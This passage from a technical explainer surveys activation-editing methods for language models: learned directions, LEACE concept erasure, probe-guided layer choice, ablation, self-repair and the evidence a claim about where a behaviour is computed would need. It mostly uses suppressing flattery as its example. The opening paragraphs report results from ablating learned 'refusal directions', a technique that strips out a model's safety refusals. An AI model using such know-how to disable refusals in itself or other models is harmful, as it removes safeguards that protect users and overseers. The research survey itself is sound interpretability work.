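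Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, learned refusal directions with a penalty of this kind. Ablating them worked about as well as ablating difference-in-means directions and lowered TruthfulQA scores less in all seven models. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score fell from 55.8 to 51.4 with the learned direction and to 47.8 with difference in means. The average loss was 40% smaller with learned directions. But they took the layer, one of the hardest things to choose, from the earlier difference-in-means selection.

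Wollschläger and colleagues also found regions of directions that affect refusal, and directions at right angles that still influence each other through later layers. Gradient descent from a new random start may therefore end on a different direction, and the loss gives no way to identify any of them as the one the model itself uses.

Learned directions also did well on harmless reasoning tasks. Mueller and colleagues looked for where a model stores the carried 1 in an addition. They took the activation's component along candidate directions from one sum and inserted it into another. If the directions are right, inserting the component from 30 + 47, which carries nothing, should make the model answer 17 + 25 with 32 instead of 42. Gradient descent adjusts the directions so that the model gives the predicted answer as often as possible. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it did so 65% of the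 time, compared with 58% for a method that selected existing coordinates. In Gemma 2 2B, learned directions did worse than that method, at 35% compared with 43%, although they did best across the benchmark's tasks overall. Unlike flattery, these tasks have short answers that a program can check, so the substitute objective is very close to the real goal.

### Erasing a concept in closed form

A closed-form method calculates the edit directly, without trials or gradient steps. The best known is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). *LEACE* (2023) proves that giving every class, such as flattering and neutral, the same average activation is necessary and sufficient to prevent all linear classifiers from achieving a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss. A linear classifier scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates, and convex losses include the usual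 ones for training classifiers.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves activations the least, in mean squared distance, among all edits made of a matrix and a constant shift. For two classes whose averages differ by Δ, the formula reduces to

h' = h − Δ · [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹Δ]

where μ is the overall average activation and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. Like ablation, LEACE subtracts along the difference in means. The difference is in how it measures the amount to subtract: it gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons.

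Suppose flattery adds 1 to each of two coordinates. Each coordinate has mean 0 overall, their variances are 1 and 4, and they are uncorrelated. Ablation subtracts half the sum of the coordinates from each, while LEACE subtracts 0.8 times the first plus 0.2 times the second from both.

| | Full ablation | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral activation (0, 2) becomes | (−1, 1) | (−0.4, 1.6) |
| Mean squared change | 2.5 | 1.6 |
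| Difference in averages left | 0 | 0 |

The second coordinate is a poor guide to flattery here, so LEACE mostly ignores it and disturbs the neutral activation less.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that full ablation of a difference in means is a special case of LEACE, which applies when activations average 0 and every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions, as the shared direction at the last layer showed. They also prove that under the same conditions w = 2 is the smallest edit that exactly reverses the linear relation between activation and concept. Neither result covers the strengths in between. LEACE fixes the strength, even though a weaker edit sometimes works better on the behaviour.

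In a test that removed gender from the activations of the language model BERT, LEACE took about a hundredth as long as RLACE, a gradient-based method. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as training a linear predictor to recover the concept and a projection to prevent that recovery. But LEACE needs a good estimate of Σ, which has about 14.5 million distinct entries for a stream of 5,376 dimensions. The experiments on larger models used about 4 million tokens to fit it, whereas a difference in means can be estimated from a few hundred replies.

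### What a guarantee about linear readout leaves out

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover a concept after linear erasure, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear. Suppose neutral replies have a component of 0 along some direction, and flattering ones have +1 or −1 equally often. Both groups average 0, so no weighted sum helps, but an MLP that responds to the component's absolute value can tell them apart perfectly.

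Even a linear score can still help rank replies. If nine in ten flattering replies have a component of 1 and the tenth has −9, the average is again 0, but a flattering reply ranks above a neutral one 90% of the time. The guarantee covers average loss, which the −9 dominates, but not ranking.

The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole, not to each part of it. *LEACE* removed gender from activations for short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised it to 0.158. This can happen because women and men can have the same average activations overall but different averages within a profession. Similarly, an edit could equalise the averages for flattering and neutral replies across all topics but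 leave the replies easy to distinguish on poetry. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* imposes the condition separately within each group of a task.

Two edits with the same linear guarantee can damage a language model by very different amounts. *LEACE* also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an older method that can give the same guarantee, raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL's extra damage must come from other information it removed.

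The small overall change doesn't protect any particular ability, either. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), a paper on removing objects and styles from image generators, notes that a least-squares solution minimises the total error but may still distort individual concepts it should preserve, especially those correlated with the target. SPLINCE, a later relative of LEACE, erases one concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and a task label the user chooses. A user could remove flattery and protect enthusiasm this way, but would have to think of enthusiasm beforehand and label examples of it.

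LEACE can calculate a good candidate edit, but only testing can show whether that edit stops the model from flattering people. The paper lists tests on narrower concepts, with behavioural measures, as future work.

### Using geometry to narrow the search

The methods set different parts of a configuration and need different information.

| Method | Sets | Leaves open | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by d′ | Layer | Strength | Labelled replies |
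| Optimal ablation | Replacement value | Layer, direction, strength | Gradients, benign prompts |
| Learned direction | Direction | Layer | Gradients, target texts |
| LEACE | Direction, replacement value, full strength | Layer | Labels, many activations |
| Black-box search | Anything in the search space | What the space leaves out | A score for each trial |

The most successful shortcuts already combined geometry or gradients with testing. *Sweep Less, Steer More* used d′ to shortlist three layers, then tested to choose among those layers and among the strengths. Miao and colleagues used geometry to fix two settings and testing to choose the third. Gu and colleagues took a similar approach to searching over weight changes, using gradients to supply the directions.

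Shortlisting layers can free up replies for testing each remaining combination on more prompts. For an edit at one of 62 layers with five possible strengths, testing all 310 combinations on 100 prompts each takes 31,000 replies. Shortlisting three layers leaves 15 combinations, and testing those on 400 prompts each takes 6,000 replies. This uses about a fifth as many replies and halves the standard error of each score, so the top-scoring combination is less likely to have won by chance.

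The shortlist may leave out the best layer, and then no number of trials can find it. Neighbouring layers have similar activations and so tend to have similar values of d′, which means the top three may amount to one choice. It is safer to use geometry for the starting point and keep the search space wide. If the suggested configuration scores badly, TPE puts it in the bad group and searches elsewhere. Reserving a third of the trials for random layers would also test the ranking. If one of those layers scores clearly best, d′ is a poor guide for that behaviour.

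Gradients and search can be combined, since each handles what the other can't. Gradient descent can learn a direction at each of several layers from target texts, and a black-box search can then use the judge to choose the layer and strength. A direction with thousands of free coordinates can fit the quirks of its training prompts far more closely than a single strength can, so the search should score the direction on different prompts, and the final test needs a third set.

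None of these papers compared its method with a black-box search over ablation edits given the same compute. The case for a hybrid therefore rests on steering results and on the number of trials a shortlist would save. When the edit has only one layer and one strength to choose, a full sweep is feasible, and running it once would show where the shortlisted layers rank.

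## Does the best layer show where a behaviour is computed?

Suppose a search for an edit against flattery tries every layer, and layer 14 scores best. This means that, of the edits tried, the one at layer 14 gave the best balance between removing flattery and preserving other outputs. It might have scored best because ablation does unusually little damage at that layer, so the result doesn't show that the model computes flattery there.

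The best layer to ablate may not be where the behaviour is computed, because the residual stream carries information well past the layer that produced it. Suppose layer 9 adds a component that leads to flattery, and layer 20 uses it to choose the opening words. If no layer in between uses or changes the component, ablating the stream after any layer from 9 to 19 works equally well. The search could then pick layer 14 because of chance differences in the scores, even if that layer has nothing to do with flattery.

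The best layer is even weaker evidence of where a behaviour is computed when researchers remove one direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, because the chosen layer is then only where they measured the direction.

### Where a probe reads best and where ablation hurts most

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a layer's activations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether the layer where a probe does best is also the layer where ablating the probe's direction does most harm. It used two transformers, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and Mamba-130M, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. Jiang trained each model to track how many brackets were open at each point in a string, with four seeds per model, and then ablated one layer at a time.

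The table counts layers from 0. Drops are percentages of the model's accuracy above chance, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | Layers | Best probe layer | Drop there | Most harmful layer | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

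In all three models, ablation did the most harm at a layer before the one where the probe was most accurate. Ablating random directions at the most harmful layers reduced performance by only 0.3% to 0.5%, so the harm depended on which direction was removed. A stricter control used random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction, and ablating these reduced performance by at most 0.4%.

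The result is clear for Mamba but not for the transformers. The drops varied so much between seeds that the difference between the two layers is only about 1.2 standard errors in Pythia-160M and 1.5 in Pythia-410M, compared with 4.6 in Mamba. These are rough figures that treat the results at the two layers as independent. The two peaks were also at different layers only on the bracket task. On the parity task, which requires tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, both peaks were at layer 11 in Pythia-160M.

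The best probe layer is also partly arbitrary. On the bracket task in Pythia-160M, the probe scored at or near its maximum from layer 6 upwards. Jiang also used a rule of choosing the first layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. In Pythia-160M, this gives a layer between 6 and 10, depending on the seed, a range that includes the most harmful layer, 7. In Mamba, it gives layers 20 to 23, which are still after the most harmful layer.

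Ties had a larger effect in smaller, four-layer models, where probes scored exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers. In one of these models, a Mamba, tie-breaking selected layer 2 with two seeds and layer 3 with the other two. Ablation reduced performance by 12% to 14% at layer 2 but did not reduce it at layer 3. Averaging the four results would have made the models look very different, when only the choice of layer had changed.

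### Why one ablated direction is not a test of necessity

A large drop after ablation suggests that the model needed the information, and no drop suggests that it didn't, but both conclusions assume that the ablation removed it. Jiang checked this by fitting a new probe to the ablated activations of the small models. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 points of the original.

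This can happen when a layer stores the same information twice. Suppose flattering replies have the activation (1, 1) and neutral ones (0, 0), and a probe uses only the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), so a new probe can still distinguish the replies by the second coordinate. If later layers use the first coordinate, the flattery stops even though the information is still there. The flattery continues if they use the second, even though the model depends on the information.

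The objection seems to apply less directly to difference in means. In the same example, the difference is (1, 1), so ablating it removes both copies. Full ablation along a layer's own difference in means always makes the two group averages equal, which is the condition *LEACE* gives for defeating linear classifiers. A linear copy can still remain if the strength is below 1 or the direction comes from another layer, and a nonlinear copy can remain in any case.

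For a better test of necessity, Jiang removed one probe direction after another, fitting a new probe each time. The process stopped when probes did no better than chance, or after 256 of the 768 dimensions. On parity, the models' accuracy above chance fell by these amounts:

| Model | One direction | Up to 256 directions | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.6% | 71% | 2.4% |
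| Mamba-130M | 0.02% | 89% | 1.3% |

Both models depended heavily on the information, although ablating one direction had made it look almost irrelevant. However, only 4 of 16 runs in the larger test reached chance before the limit, and removing that many directions can damage a model whatever they contain. On the bracket task, ablating 256 random directions reduced Pythia-160M's performance by 42%.

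### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers had the same problem earlier, when they tried to change facts a model had learned. Causal tracing, a method for locating such a fact, adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then copies the original activations back at a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The layers that restore most of that probability presumably carry the fact.

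Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared these locations with the best places to edit. They used ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single MLP, to replace each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew with a false one. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, edits were slightly less successful when tracing pointed more strongly to that layer (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

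ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact, the goal closest to ablation. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They still think tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but they treat where to intervene as a separate question.

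Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how one location can look special when others work as well. They tried to make Alpaca 7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. When they computed the edit vectors from average activations, heads chosen by probes clearly beat random ones. When they learned the edits by gradient descent, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit to all the heads. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these matched the edit to all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

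So the first comparison mostly measured how well the simple vectors worked at each head. A search over difference-in-means directions has the same weakness. Layer 14 may score best because the averages give a cleaner direction there, and a better direction at layer 20 might work just as well.

Other results since 2023 are mixed. Tracing effects peaked in the early layers of two Llama models, but *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) found that editing those layers harmed the models' general abilities, so it edited middle layers instead. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), edits guided by four ways of locating a capability did no better than untargeted edits, though one comparison lacked complete random controls. By contrast, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined tracing with two other tests and found that the layers these identified were important for making a model selectively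 forget particular people.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers one explanation for the failures. It argues that tracing tends to find the parts of a model that extract a fact for the output, but edits last better when they target the parts that look the fact up.

### Probe accuracy as a guide to layers

Probes take little compute, so researchers still use them to choose layers. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to steer Gemma 2 2B towards replies that people prefer, testing layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 separately. Layer 12 gave the lowest loss, and a probe that told preferred replies from rejected ones was also most accurate there.

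| Layer | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 54.00% | 54.75% | 53.00% | 49.50% |

Ferrao and colleagues present this as independent support for layer 12, but it is very weak. The probe's test set had 200 samples, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, far more than the gap between the top three layers. A random pick from four layers would also have matched the sweep's result a quarter of the time.

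Larger comparisons show no consistent relationship between how well a probe works at a layer and how well steering works there. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) steered speech models to reduce differences in accuracy between groups of speakers. In one test on Whisper, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its benefit from steering was 0.004. The best layer was 9 for the probe and 23 for steering. In a test on HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layer was 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied three models that handle several kinds of input. The best probe layer ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the model, and the best steering layer ranged from 48% to 74%.

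Information can remain in a layer after the model has finished using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but changing those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although a probe read the count from them poorly.

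A probe can also score perfectly at every layer, in which case its accuracy can't rank them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the full activation scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, while intervening had its largest effect at layer 5. A graded measure such as d′ avoids some of these ties.

### Redundancy and self-repair

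A behaviour may have no single location. The ROME results show redundancy in editing, since Hase and colleagues found that eight of the nine layers they tested were almost equally good for overwriting a fact. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. With ablation, redundancy can have the opposite effect and make every layer look useless, as in the earlier example where either of two layers could produce flattery on its own.

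In self-repair, later layers respond to the edit by changing what they add, which makes up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from an unrelated prompt, then recorded how much each later layer added to the score of the model's preferred token. Some later attention layers added more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower that score lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

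Self-repair of this size can change which layer looks best, for example when two layers both raise the score of "Brilliant" but later layers compensate only when the first is ablated.

| | Layer 14 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the score | 2 | 1 |
| Later layers restore | 1.4 | 0 |
| Fall after ablation | 0.6 | 1 |

A search would select layer 26, although layer 14 contributes twice as much to the behaviour in the unedited model. Later layers have an advantage in the search because fewer layers follow them to undo the edit.

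The amount of repair is hard to predict. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found repair across several model families when they ablated single attention heads, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation alone, which enlarges what the ablation leaves. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that later parts of the model oppose the ablated part even before the ablation, and that they don't respond to the damage but simply have less to cancel.

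The effect of steering can fade in a similar way. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering one layer disappeared within a few layers, while the effect of steering a range of layers lasted to the output.

### What would be evidence of location?

A sharp optimum can still be informative. If the same layer is best with new seeds and new prompts, its neighbours do much worse, and ablating random directions there has no effect, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Information that only passes through the stream, as in the example of layers 9 and 20, would give a flat stretch of equally good layers. A sharp optimum suggests that the model's use of the information changes in some way near that layer.

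Some studies have found this kind of specificity. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traced capabilities to particular attention heads, and ablating those heads removed or changed the capabilities. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads that take over when a known set of three heads is missing. Ablating those three identified the backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The study then picked the 16 sets that best matched the real set in depth and damage from 5,000 random sets of three. Ablating those sets gave a score of 0.40, so the backups depended on which heads were missing and not on the amount of damage.

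Someone who only wants less flattery doesn't need to know whether layer 14 computes it, provided the edit works on new prompts. The question matters for explaining the model, or for monitoring it. As Wang and Veitch point out, watching a few heads for signs of a behaviour is unreliable if changes elsewhere can produce the same behaviour. A claim about location would need to survive several checks:

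| Check | Other explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Repeat the search with independent seeds and new prompts | The layer won by luck |
| Report the score of every layer | Many layers are tied |
| Ablate random directions with similar variance | Any edit at that layer has the effect |
| Learn a good direction at other layers too | The direction was better, not the location |
| Fit a new probe after the ablation | The information is still there |
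| Ablate layers in pairs | Another layer acts as a backup |
| Edit only what the layer itself adds | Earlier layers produced the component |

The seeds have to be independent, because searches that start from the same random trials, as some of Young's did, can agree for that reason alone.

The most direct way to check whether a layer computes a behaviour is to remove the direction only from what that layer adds to the residual stream. If ablating the whole stream after layer 14 stops the flattery, but removing the direction from layer 14's own contribution does not, then layer 14 was passing on a component that earlier layers had produced.

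Copying activations from one run into another can't settle where a behaviour is computed. In Mamba-130M, Jiang copied the activation after layer 22 at a single position from one parity input to another, restoring 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's score. Copying the activation after the final layer restores 100% in any model, wherever the computation took place, because the output depends only on that activation.
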